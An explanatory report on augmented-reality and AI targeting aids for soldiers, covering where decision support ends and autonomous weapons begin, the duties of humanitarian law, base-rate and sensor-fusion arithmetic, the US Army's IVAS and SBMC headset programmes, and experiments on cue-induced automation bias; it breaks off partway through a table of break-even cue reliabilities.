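# Augmented-reality and AI targeting aids: where decision support becomes an autonomous weapon

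## How an attack is decided, and which parts a machine can take over

Targeting aids are devices and programs that help soldiers find, recognise and attack a target. Some, such as augmented-reality headsets and digital rifle sights, add marks to what the soldier sees, for example a box around a vehicle or an arrow pointing towards a person at the edge of view. Others are programs used in a headquarters that search satellite images, phone signals and social media posts and suggest what to attack. Many of the newer aids rely on machine learning, meaning that the program learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

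Law and military policy treat all of these as aids as long as a human decides whether to attack. A weapon that selects and strikes a target without a human's approval is an autonomous weapon, and states have argued for more than a decade about special rules for such weapons. In November 2026, Anews reported, they gave a group of government experts in Geneva two more years to work on an instrument, without settling whether it will be legally binding. Most of that debate is about autonomous weapons, not aids, so it matters a good deal how a system is classified. The distinction is not always clear, because the same software can serve as an aid or as part of an autonomous weapon, and a human who approves every suggestion without checking contributes very little to the decision.

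### The six steps of an attack

An attack on a single target has six steps: detecting something, identifying it, selecting it as a target, deciding to attack, engaging it (applying force) and assessing the result. Military doctrines divide the process differently. An older US Army manual, *FM 3-60*, has four stages, "Decide, Detect, Deliver, Assess", and puts the decision first. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) starts even earlier, with the goals of the whole targeting effort and the target lists that follow from them. This report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute adds that the phases overlap and run in both directions. Other people may already have made much of the decision by the time a soldier sees a target.

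Detection means noticing that something in view might matter. Without aids, it is slow work. The US Army article *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes soldiers watching video from small drones and searching large areas of terrain for long periods. Army engineers want software to pick out threats in the video and report them to the squad. Such software traditionally cleans up the image, picks out regions that move or differ from their surroundings, and compares features of those regions with stored models of targets (Ratches, 2011, *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*). Newer programs learn the features from examples. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists soldiers, weapons, tanks and aircraft among the things such programs can recognise in live sensor feeds.

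Identification has several levels of detail. For a ground vehicle, Ratches starts with whether it has tracks or wheels, then whether it is a truck or a tank, then which model of tank. Sometimes the soldier needs to know whether it is the specific vehicle whose crew planted a bomb. A soldier who detects a person must also work out whether that person has hostile intent, which Ratches counts among the hardest tasks. An unaided soldier judges this from context, such as what the person did a minute ago and who is standing nearby. Software may well recognise a rifle, but the man holding it could be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals.

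Selection is the choice of one candidate target over the others. Without software, a commander chooses using reports, a map and a sense of what the enemy is about to do. A program can rank the candidates or nominate some of them. Blanchard and Bruun note that a system that sets priorities affects which potential targets its user sees and concentrates on.

Then someone has to decide whether to attack now, with this weapon. An unaided human weighs what the attack would achieve against whom else it might hurt. Software can help with parts of this judgment, for example by estimating civilian casualties or suggesting a munition. An autonomous weapon in effect leaves this step out. A person chooses in advance what type of target it may hit and switches it on, and after that nobody decides whether to attack the particular tank or person in front of the sensor.

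For a rifleman, engagement means aiming and pulling the trigger. Software can help him aim, or steer a munition onto an object he has marked. Assessment means looking to see what happened, and a mistake at this stage can lead directly to a second attack. Software can help estimate the damage.

### Aids, decision support and autonomous weapons

Aided target recognition is software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data and points them out to a person with a cue (a box, arrow, highlight or sound). The person then judges whether the cue is right, how much it matters and what to do about it. Ratches distinguishes this from automatic target recognition, which involves no such human judgment, as when a missile's seeker finds the target in the last part of the flight. According to Ratches, the main value of both is that they shorten the time needed to find and engage targets.

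Decision-support systems are the wider category. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect people in armed conflict. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes these systems as computerised tools that bring data sources together and present analyses, recommendations and predictions to decision-makers. This description covers both a box in a headset and a list of proposed targets on a staff officer's screen.

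The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. After a human activates it, its sensors trigger the use of force when something matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Such a weapon does not need AI; a landmine fits the definition. The definition excludes decision-support systems and weapons whose only autonomy is in other functions, such as navigation or "locking on" to a target that someone defined beforehand.

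The expert group in Geneva that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) uses similar words. Its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The convention's 128 states parties agreed on elements of a definition in September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). In an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explains that the test is what a system can do, and that a group of targets determined by the attackers themselves differs from a category within which the system chooses.

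The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that recognition software can be used for decision support or in an autonomous weapon. A program that finds tanks in a video feed is decision support if its output goes to a screen, but part of an autonomous weapon if that output goes to a launcher with no human in between. A change of mode can be enough to turn one into the other. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that detects and selects targets. In manual mode the operator engages the target, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently.

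An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. How much safety the human adds depends on how likely they are to notice the mistake.

### What the law requires of the person who attacks

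Three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, apply to every attack. Their main treaty source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, while soldiers gain protection if they surrender or lie wounded. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the protocol presumes that he or she is. Sensors may provide little evidence for these judgments. In an example from the ICRC, the movements of a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands may look similar in sensor data to those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

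Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker can expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must make this comparison for each attack, before launching it. Destroying a tank on a road at dawn may be proportionate, but destroying the same tank an hour later may not be if it has moved beside a market.

The duty of precautions, the most practical of them, requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a soldier under fire is required to do less than a planner with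 a week to spare. Because the duty to cancel continues after the attack has begun, instructions issued in advance do not fulfil it.

The ICRC holds that these duties fall on humans, who must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful. Software may inform that judgement but not replace it. The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for a person who attacks solely because of a system's output, without considering the other information reasonably available.

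### Ten fighters among a thousand people

An invented example shows how important that other information can be. A drone's camera shows 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters. Recognition software marks 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else, so it marks 9 fighters and about 50 other people (5% of 990 is 49.5).

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Others | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
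| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the roughly 59 people marked, or about 15%, are fighters. A soldier who attacked everyone marked would attack about 50 people who are not fighters.

Three numbers produce this result. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the software marks, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of everything else that it also marks, here 5%. The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system looks at, before it classifies anything, and here that is 1%. The share of marks that are right follows from them:

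(hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 15%

Most of the marks are wrong because the 5% applies to the 990 people who aren't fighters, while the 90% applies to only the 10 who are. In a crowd of 1,000 with 100 fighters, the same software would mark 90 fighters and 45 others, so two thirds of its marks would be right. With only one fighter in the crowd, fewer than 2% would be. For the same reason, a buyer learns very little from a claim of "95% accuracy". With 10 fighters among 1,000 people, this software classifies about 95% of them correctly, but a program that never marked anyone would classify 99% correctly.

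Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which is how closely something must resemble a target before the software marks it, but the software then also misses more real targets. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate to 1% and the hit rate to 60%. The software now marks 6 of the 10 fighters and about 10 others, and it misses 4 fighters who may be about to shoot. Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve of detections against false alarms, and a better program moves the whole curve. Whoever sets the threshold chooses a point on the curve and so decides which mistakes to accept, usually long before the soldier puts the headset on.

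The rates also depend on the test conditions. Ratches stresses that each curve holds only for one program, one scene and one set of training and test images, and that a change in the background or in the target's condition can alter the result. He also reports that tests on simulated images gave about the same detection rates as tests on real ones but very different false-alarm rates. That difference matters because most errors are false alarms when targets are rare. His survey dates from 2011 and its performance figures are out of date, but performance still depends on test conditions. In *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a US Army Research Laboratory presentation, Tweedell (2022) warned that aided target recognition can break down in situations for which it was not trained, or when adversaries change their appearance or tactics.

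If a soldier must review each mark before firing, the result depends on whether the soldier has other evidence and uses it. Judged by the mark alone, a marked person is far more likely not to be a fighter, and it is hard to see how such a mark could by itself satisfy the duty to verify. If the soldier has other evidence and time to use it, and rejects nine in ten of the wrong marks while keeping all the right ones, 9 fighters and about 5 others remain. That is still a bad result, because more than a third of the attacks would fall on the wrong people, but about 45 people would be spared. A soldier who sees only the same grainy picture with a box drawn on it may have no basis for rejecting a mark. Even a soldier who has other evidence may fail to reject wrong marks because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

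Formally, both soldiers decided to attack, and both systems were aids. Telling the systems apart requires knowing which steps each machine took and whether the soldier could have decided otherwise.

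## The US Army's headsets: from IVAS to Soldier Borne Mission Command

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a pair of goggles that laid tactical information and camera images over what a soldier saw. Microsoft adapted it for the US Army from its commercial augmented-reality headset, HoloLens. The contract allowed up to $21.88 billion over ten years, and the Army planned to buy 121,500 sets, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022).

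A set consisted of a see-through head-mounted display, which held thermal and low-light cameras and a compass, plus a small computer called a puck, a radio and three batteries. This list comes from *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's office for testing equipment under realistic conditions. The radio let soldiers pass data to others in their company. A short-range wireless link sent the picture from a soldier's thermal rifle sight to the display, so he could aim without putting his eye to the sight.

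The Army wanted IVAS to help soldiers detect, identify and engage the enemy, but the soldier still selected the target and decided whether to fire, so IVAS was clearly an aid. Its tests showed that an aid can interfere with a soldier's judgement without taking over any of the decision.

### What the tests found

The most important test took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out three 72-hour missions, one with its usual equipment and two with IVAS 1.0, the first version the Army bought in quantity. Soldiers also fired on three ranges (individually, in pairs and as a squad) by day and night, with and without the headset.

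The company did better on its missions with the old equipment, but that comparison is weak because it sets two missions against one. On the range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. This is stronger evidence, since soldiers fired there with both sets of equipment, but DOT&E published no hit rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was.

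Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea, eyestrain or tunnel vision. Stars and Stripes (2022), citing a summary by the test office, reported that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms within three hours, a small part of a 72-hour mission.

The soldiers' other complaints included poor vision in low light, limited peripheral vision and difficulty shooting. They also complained that they could not distinguish friend from foe, the problem that matters most for the law of armed conflict. DOT&E doesn't trace this problem to a particular part, but a poor image is a likely cause. At night soldiers saw the scene largely through the headset's cameras, so they could identify people only by what the cameras showed clearly. Some soldiers also worried that the display's glow could give away their position at long distances, according to Engadget's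 *Microsoft's HoloLens headsets are giving US Army testers nausea*.

In a March 2022 trial, the headset met its requirement for the average time between failures that stopped the whole system, but the June result was worse. The average time between failures of essential functions had not improved over three successive versions. A year earlier, in a passage that Janes quotes, DOT&E had written that soldiers lacked confidence in their ability to fight "effectively and safely" while wearing IVAS.

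Federal Times' *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022) reports that Nickolas Guertin, who headed the test office, urged the Army to improve the headset before issuing it more widely, though he did not call it a failure. The Army's product manager, Lieutenant Colonel Denny Dresch, blamed three engineering problems: unstable software, an unsuitable low-light sensor and an uncomfortable shape, according to NTSA's *Army Hopeful Troubled Headset Program Is Finally Looking Up*.

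Shortly before the test, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the Army surveyed soldiers after each trial but had never set a minimum level of approval that IVAS had to reach before the Army bought it. The inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on goggles that soldiers might not want to use. The Army replied that this sum was only a contract ceiling, and that soldiers had also disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses at first. The Army's point about early dislike is a fair response to the criticism of its surveys, but it doesn't explain why soldiers hit fewer targets.

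### How the programme passed to Anduril

Microsoft and the Army then redesigned the headset. Version 1.1 had a better low-light sensor, and version 1.2 had a new shape, with a flat, hinged display that soldiers could flip up. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the redesign also moved the computer from the chest to the back of the helmet. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage*, the field of view shrank from 70 to 60 degrees, which helped reduce image distortion and eye fatigue.

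Two infantry squads tried version 1.2 in August 2024, according to DOT&E, and the Army scheduled a full operational assessment for April 2025. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to hand its contract to Anduril, a defence company founded by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus. The Army agreed in April, cancelled the assessment and stopped work on IVAS, according to a later edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. No operational assessment was therefore made of whether the redesign had fixed the faults of 2022.

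The nearly 10,000 headsets of versions 1.0 and 1.1 will stay in storage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, called them obsolete and cited an Army evaluation in which soldiers found that the headsets "did not perform better than existing equipment" (Army Times, *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*). The Army still uses prototypes of version 1.2 as stand-ins while it develops the successor, and soldiers have worn them on the US-Mexico border, Task & Purpose reported.

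### Soldier Borne Mission Command: what exists so far

The successor to IVAS is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). According to Majumdar's *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*, the Army wants it to combine mixed reality with networked information so that soldiers can identify and eliminate threats in time. The name reflects a change of emphasis from IVAS, which mainly helped soldiers see and aim, though it also had a radio. The new headsets are supposed to let a soldier use information from the whole network and control machines on it.

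Three companies are building prototypes. The Army chose Anduril and the start-up Rivet in September 2025 and later added Elbit Systems of America, the American arm of an Israeli defence company. The companies are at different stages, and it is easy to confuse a headset that soldiers have tried with one that the Army has accepted.

Anduril's design is part of its EagleEye family of headsets, which it developed with Meta, the eyewear brand Oakley and other partners. For the first phase, it built glasses with a display, a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors that folds down over them, a computer, a battery and a controller. The company made headsets in the "low hundreds", and soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried some near Seattle in the summer of 2026. Quay Barnett, who runs the business at Anduril, at first said the company had delivered them. Anduril later clarified that it still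 owned the headsets and had made no formal delivery under the contract, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). The company was also waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers' opinions.

Barnett said the first design was not the right solution for use at night. The second design puts digital night vision close to the eye, with a field of view about 70% wider than current night-vision equipment. Anduril is to deliver 170 prototypes of the second design, and testing should begin in late January or early February 2027. Barnett said the Army could choose a supplier and order production in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Anduril says it can already make thousands.

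Rivet is further along in formal deliveries. By October 2026 it had delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army, its chief executive Dave Marra told Military Times. The prototypes are rugged smart glasses called the Hard Spec, which Rivet also wants to sell for other uses, such as showing a mechanic the steps of an aircraft repair. Elbit America won a $120.5 million contract, announced in March 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*). A company official expected Elbit to deliver and test prototypes within the year, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*.

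Most published claims about how well the new headsets work come from the companies that make them. DOT&E has said it will cover SBMC in future annual reports. Until it does, there is nothing comparable to the 2022 test, in which soldiers did the same tasks with and without the equipment.

### How a mark reaches the soldier's eye

Anduril's headsets run on Lattice, its software platform for connecting sensors, drones and other equipment. Road to VR reports that EagleEye can draw on data from the wider Lattice network as well as the helmet's sensors. The display may therefore mark something that neither the soldier nor those sensors can detect.

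Suppose a drone spots a man behind a wall 300 metres from a soldier. The details differ between products, but the information has to pass through roughly these steps:

1. The drone's camera records the man as a pattern of light or heat.
2. Recognition software finds that pattern in the image and scores how closely it resembles a person, or a person with a weapon.
3. Sensor fusion compares the detection with those of other sensors. The software has to work out whether two sensors have found the same man or two different men, and then combine their data into one estimate.
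4. The system calculates where the man is from the drone's position, its height and the angle of its camera. It also needs the soldier's own position and the direction in which his head is pointing.
5. Registration turns these positions into a place on the display, so that the mark coincides with the man, or with the part of the wall that he is behind.
6. The display shows the mark, perhaps as a box with a label.
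7. The soldier responds. He can fire, warn others, ask for another look or ignore the mark.

An error at one step carries over into the next. If the software mistakes a shovel for a rifle in step 2, the display will show the wrong label however accurate the registration is. The soldier may also not know what score the drone's software gave the man, because a box on the display looks the same at 55% as at 95% unless the designer chose to show the difference. With the man behind a wall, the soldier cannot check by looking.

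### When the mark is in the wrong place

Suppose the headset's estimate of where the soldier is looking is wrong by 1 degree. The mark then lands to one side of the man by

distance × tan(error) = 300 m × tan(1°) ≈ 5.2 m.

With a five-metre error, the software can recognise a fighter correctly and the headset can still mark a shopkeeper standing five metres from him. To keep the mark within half a metre of the fighter at that range, the angular error must stay below about 0.1 degrees.

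The error in metres grows with distance. The same 1 degree puts the mark about 45 centimetres off at 25 metres, but more than 10 metres off at 600 metres. A headset that works well in a training building can therefore mislead its wearer across a valley. Steel and electrical equipment can disturb a magnetic compass by more than 1 degree, which is one reason designers combine compasses with cameras and motion sensors.

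Errors in position, by contrast, shift marks more at close range. If the system places the soldier 5 metres to the left of where he is, a mark 300 metres away shifts by about 1 degree in his view, but one 20 metres away shifts by about 14 degrees. In a house, the mark could appear in the wrong room. Designers have to control both kinds of error because soldiers fight at both distances.

Delay adds to the problem. If a soldier turns his head at 60 degrees a second and the display lags by a twentieth of a second, the marks appear 3 degrees out of place until his head stops. At 300 metres, that is almost 16 metres. Old reports also cause errors, because people move. A man walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 30 metres in 20 seconds, so a perfectly registered mark based on an old report can fall on an empty doorway or on someone else who has since stepped into it.

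How a headset shows the scene affects which of these errors matter. With see-through glasses, the mark has to line up with the real world. A soldier using digital night vision looks at a camera picture instead, and software can draw a box on the pixels where it detected a person, so the box stays on that person even if the compass is wrong. This is an advantage of Anduril's second design, but only for things the headset's own cameras can see. A mark that comes from a drone still depends on all the position estimates.

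All of these figures are calculated from geometry, not measured on any Army headset. They show how accurate a headset would have to be. A buyer could ask for test results at 25, 300 and 600 metres, with the wearer both still and moving.

### When two sensors make the same mistake

Makers often present sensor fusion as a remedy for false alarms, and it can work very well, provided the sensors make different mistakes. In the earlier hypothetical crowd of 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters, only about 15% of the people the software marked were fighters.

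Adding a second sensor with the same error rates, and marking a person only if both sensors flag him, raises the share of correct marks to about 77% if the sensors' errors are independent. Both sensors then flag 81% of the fighters (90% × 90%), or about 8 people, and 0.25% of the others (5% × 5%), or between 2 and 3 people.

Odds give the same result. A flag is 18 times as likely for a fighter as for someone else (90% ÷ 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 18. Those odds start at 10 to 990. One flag raises them to 180 to 990, or about 15%, and a second raises them to 3,240 to 990, or 77%.

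If the two sensors always make the same errors, they flag the same 9 fighters and the same 50 or so other people, so the second flag leaves the share of correct marks at 15%. The table also shows intermediate cases, assuming the sensors still miss fighters independently.

| Share of the first sensor's false flags that the second repeats | Fighters marked | Others marked | Marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
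| 5% (independent errors) | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 20% | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 50% | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |
| 100% (all errors shared) | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |

If the second sensor repeats just one in five of the first sensor's false flags, more than half of the marks are wrong again.

Thermal and low-light cameras tend to make different mistakes when detecting people. A warm rock may fool the thermal camera and a bush shaped like a man may fool the low-light camera, but few objects fool both. However, a civilian farmer with a rifle looks like an armed man to both cameras. Fusing their images is therefore likely to help much more with detecting people than with the legally required judgement of whether someone is a fighter or a civilian.

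A network can also turn one mistake into several reports. Suppose a drone wrongly flags a man, and three soldiers who see the mark on their displays each pass it on. If the software counts these as independent sightings, it will raise its confidence rating for the same error with each report. To prevent this, the system has to record the original source of each report.

The rule for combining sensors also matters. If both sensors must agree, about 2 fighters in the example go unmarked instead of 1. A commander who fears an ambush might prefer to mark anyone whom either sensor flags. If the sensors' errors are independent, this finds almost all 10 fighters but also marks about 97 other people, so only 9% of the marks are right. Both rules count as "sensor fusion", so a buyer can't tell from the term alone which one a system uses.

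The soldier can be treated as one more sensor in this calculation. His check removes many wrong marks only if his mistakes differ from the software's, as they will if he can see the man directly or knows that the village holds a market that morning.

### What a soldier can order from a headset

IVAS mostly gave soldiers information, while the newer systems also let them send orders to machines. According to an account from Anduril in Soldier Systems Daily, soldiers in field tests used an IVAS 1.2 headset connected to Lattice to give tasks to drones from more than three kilometres away, without a dedicated drone pilot. The account does not describe an attack.

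Other functions are still plans. Anduril is spending its own money on voice activation and on sensors that the Army's programme does not require. Barnett sees a lot of potential in frontier AI models that soldiers carry on the body. Rivet wants soldiers to command AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf), which would control drones and robots. In Marra's example, a soldier tells a drone in ordinary language that there is a target over the hill and asks it to circle there and send back video. He also wants an agent and a robot to be able to "task each other".

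In Marra's example, the soldier asks for information, and any decision to attack comes later. If the soldier ordered the drone to find and attack whatever is over the hill, the software would choose which person or vehicle to attack. The drone would then be an autonomous weapon, even though a soldier gave the order through the same glasses. If agents and robots can pass tasks to one another, it is also harder to tell who chose the target. If the soldier instead marks one object and a drone completes the attack on it, the last part of the flight raises separate questions.

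Lattice already has uses beyond headsets. In an Army counter-drone programme it is to manage sensor fusion and automated fire control, Janes reported. On 30 September 2026 the Army also gave Anduril a contract to extend a new command system whose prototype was based on Lattice. The contract could be worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, with $162.8 million awarded so far, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The Army wants sensors, applications and weapons to share one network so it can add new equipment without rebuilding the whole system. But this also means that an aid could become part of an autonomous weapon without any change to the headset, and an assessment of the headset alone would miss it.

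### Less to carry, more to look at

A soldier may have to look at a radio, a map on a phone, a night-vision device and a drone controller, each of which takes his eyes off his surroundings. Elbit America says that a single display would reduce the need to shift attention between devices, according to Taylor. Anduril stresses its display's weight, about 110 grams, and its balance, which the company worked on with Oakley. The figure excludes the computer and the battery, so it doesn't show that the soldier carries less overall.

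Another hoped-for benefit is fewer deaths from friendly fire. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, one of the Army's requirements was that the technology let soldiers act quickly "with minimal risk to friendly forces". If every soldier's equipment reports its position, a headset can mark friendly soldiers behind a hedge or in the next building, giving the wearer a reason not to fire.

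This works only for friends whose equipment is on, connected and accurately located. A soldier with a dead battery has no mark, and neither does a civilian. If soldiers learn to read "no friendly mark" as "enemy", the headset could cause the deaths it is meant to prevent. In 2022, soldiers disliked IVAS partly because they had difficulty telling friend from foe. That headset had poor image quality, so its failure does not prove that a better one would fail, but it also doesn't support the claim that a headset helps soldiers identify friends.

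The main objection is information overload. Putting four devices into one display removes the need to look down, but it does not reduce the amount of information, and a network can supply far more of it than one soldier could collect. In the example of 1,000 people, one sensor produces about 59 marks, which take almost ten minutes to check at ten seconds each. With two independent sensors there are about 11 marks, which take less than two minutes. Good fusion therefore reduces the overload that would otherwise leave the soldier to either ignore most of the marks or trust them unchecked.

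The Army's emphasis on speed makes this choice harder. Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, argued in support of the new command system that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest will win. Faster detection can make an attack safer for civilians if soldiers use the time saved to check the target, but if commanders expect them to fire sooner instead, soldiers will have only the remaining seconds to check.

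Anduril has changed its controls to reduce overload. A short press now brings up quick information and a longer one more detail, and both disappear when the soldier lets go. Barnett told DefenseScoop that some functions that used to take 21 clicks now take two. Another setting clears the display, leaving only the soldier's natural view. These changes are sensible, but they rely on a soldier under fire noticing that the display is distracting him. He may not notice, because a mark on one man can draw his eyes away from another whom the software has missed, an effect measured in experiments.

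## What experiments show about target cues in headsets

Psychologists use the term attentional tunnelling, or attention narrowing, when a mark draws a soldier's eyes away from something else. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull measured it for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998). The sixteen participants were eight civilians from the University of Illinois and eight Army personnel, most of whom worked with the university's officer-training corps.

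The participants sat in a room with pictures of hilly terrain on its walls and wore glasses that simulated a headset display. In each trial they looked for a tank, a soldier or a land mine. They also had to watch a bar in the display and press a button when it grew too long. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a sighting mark once the target was in view. Soldiers never had a cue. In one trial in ten, a nuclear device lay near the tank or the soldier. It never had a cue, but it stood out more from the background than the other targets, and the participants knew reporting it took priority.

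Participants found mines much faster with the arrows, though they found nearly all of them even without help. They found the nuclear device in 72% of trials when it lay near an uncued soldier, but in only 53% when it lay near a cued tank.

The cue may not account for the whole gap. A tank looks different from a soldier, and each trial ended once the participant had reported one object, so someone whom the arrow led straight to a tank had little time to come across the device. Those misses are still an effect of the cue, but a squad that keeps looking after it finds its first target might avoid some of them. Participants also missed the device in 28% of the trials without a cue, which means much of the problem was that they did not expect to see it.

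Later experiments found a weaker effect. Warden (2024) describes three in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University. In the first, students searched photographs of open ground on a very wide screen for one object, such as a rock, a log or a piece of metal, among 12, 24 or 37. In the second, they searched a similar scene through Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset. The scene spanned about 158 degrees and the headset's display only 43, so they had to turn their heads. In the third, students moved along a path in virtual reality. In the first two experiments, one trial in six also contained an explosive device, which was never cued and took priority over everything else.

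On the wide screen, the 47 students whose results Warden analysed missed the device 48% of the time when a cue marked the ordinary target and 43% when none did. This difference could easily be due to chance. On the headset, 33 students missed the device in almost two thirds of trials, again with no reliable difference between cued and uncued searches. Each student had only two uncued trials with the device, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The instructions may also matter, because Warden's students had to find both objects and finding the cued one did not complete their task.

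There is strong evidence that people miss rare and unexpected things, but the evidence that a cue makes this worse is more mixed. The cue's effect probably depends on whether the person keeps searching after finding the cued target.

### Following a wrong cue

A cue saves time because people otherwise inspect objects more or less one by one. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard formula for the average time this takes:

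search time = a + (n × T) ÷ 2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by 2 because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half of the objects. With a perfect cue they inspect only one, and the time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, with 32 objects, a was about 4.6 seconds and T about 0.29 seconds. The formula gives 9.2 seconds without a cue and 4.9 seconds with one, close to the measured times of 10 and 5 seconds.

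Nearly all the time a cue saves is time the person would have spent looking at other things, when they might have noticed an uncued danger. People can save more time by checking the cued target less carefully, which does no harm as long as the cue is right.

To see what happens when it is wrong, Warden and colleagues asked psychology students to search a real room through a HoloLens 2. The room held 48 objects, each made of five coloured toy blocks. Before each search, the students studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They then searched with no help or with one of three cues:

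- a green arrow that kept pointing at the target as they turned their heads
- a minimap that showed the room from above, with the target highlighted
- an icon that kept the picture of the target in view but gave no hint of where it was.

The analysis covered 56 students. The cues were always right for half of them and wrong in 17% of trials for the others. In those trials, a look-alike that differed in details such as colour and shape replaced the target, and the arrow and minimap led to it. The right response was to select an all-blue block, which meant "not present". The experimenters warned the second group that the cues might be wrong, and asked both groups to check what they selected.

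With a correct arrow, the students chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 65% without a cue, and the arrow shortened their searches by about ten seconds. With a wrong arrow, they chose correctly only 13% of the time. The minimap produced almost the same pattern. Accuracy with the icon fell much less, from 80% when it was correct to 43% when it was wrong. (The article also gives the second figure as 57%, but its error rate of about 60% fits 43%.) Each wrong-cue figure comes from only 56 trials, two for each of 28 students, but the gap between the arrow and the icon is far too large to be due to chance.

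Students misled by the arrow responded in about 11 seconds, while those who caught the error took about 41, part of which they probably spent searching the rest of the room. Most of the misled students therefore seem not to have checked the arrow, rather than to have checked it carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. Across the three cues, students overrode a wrong cue in only 23% of trials.

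Relying on the arrow was reasonable in itself. If an arrow is right 83% of the time, the odds that it points at the target are almost 5 to 1 before the student looks, so it makes sense to accept that object on less evidence than one found by chance. Checking can also introduce errors. Students with a perfectly reliable arrow were right 92% of the time, when they could have scored 100% by following it blindly. The students showed bias when they ignored differences they could have seen, especially since they had been warned to look for them.

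Wrong cues did less damage in Warden's dissertation. With a wrong cue, students made errors in 25% of trials on the wide screen and 51% on the headset, compared with 13% and 25% without any cue. The true target was always in the scene, and the wrong cue pointed at another of the scattered objects, which may have looked quite different from the picture the students remembered. On the headset, the true target was far from the cued object, so students who rejected the cue had to start a new search outside the display. This may be why they followed wrong cues more often with the headset.

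These differences suggest that automation bias varies with how closely the wrong object resembles the right one and how much work it takes to find an alternative, so a buyer cannot allow for it with a single number. When recognition software picks the wrong object, that object is likely to resemble the target. Warden and colleagues chose look-alikes because a machine-learning system might confuse them.

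### How reliable a cue has to be

By a common rule of thumb, a person with an automated aid does worse than a person alone once the aid's reliability falls below about 70%. Warden cites this figure from Wickens and Dixon (2007). The newer experiments allow a rough test of the rule.

Suppose that people are right in a share u of trials without a cue, in a share c when the cue is right and in a share w when it is wrong. If the cue is right in a share r of trials, their overall accuracy is c × r + w × (1 − r). This equals their unaided accuracy when

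r = (u − w) ÷ (c − w).

Below this value of r, the cue does more harm than good. For the arrow in the toy-block experiment, the formula gives a threshold of (65 − 13) ÷ (89 − 13), or 68%.

| Experiment and cue | Right without a cue | Right when the cue is right | Right when the cue is wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy blocks, arrow | 65% | 89% | 13% | 68% |
| Toy blocks, icon | 65% | 80% | 43% | 59% |
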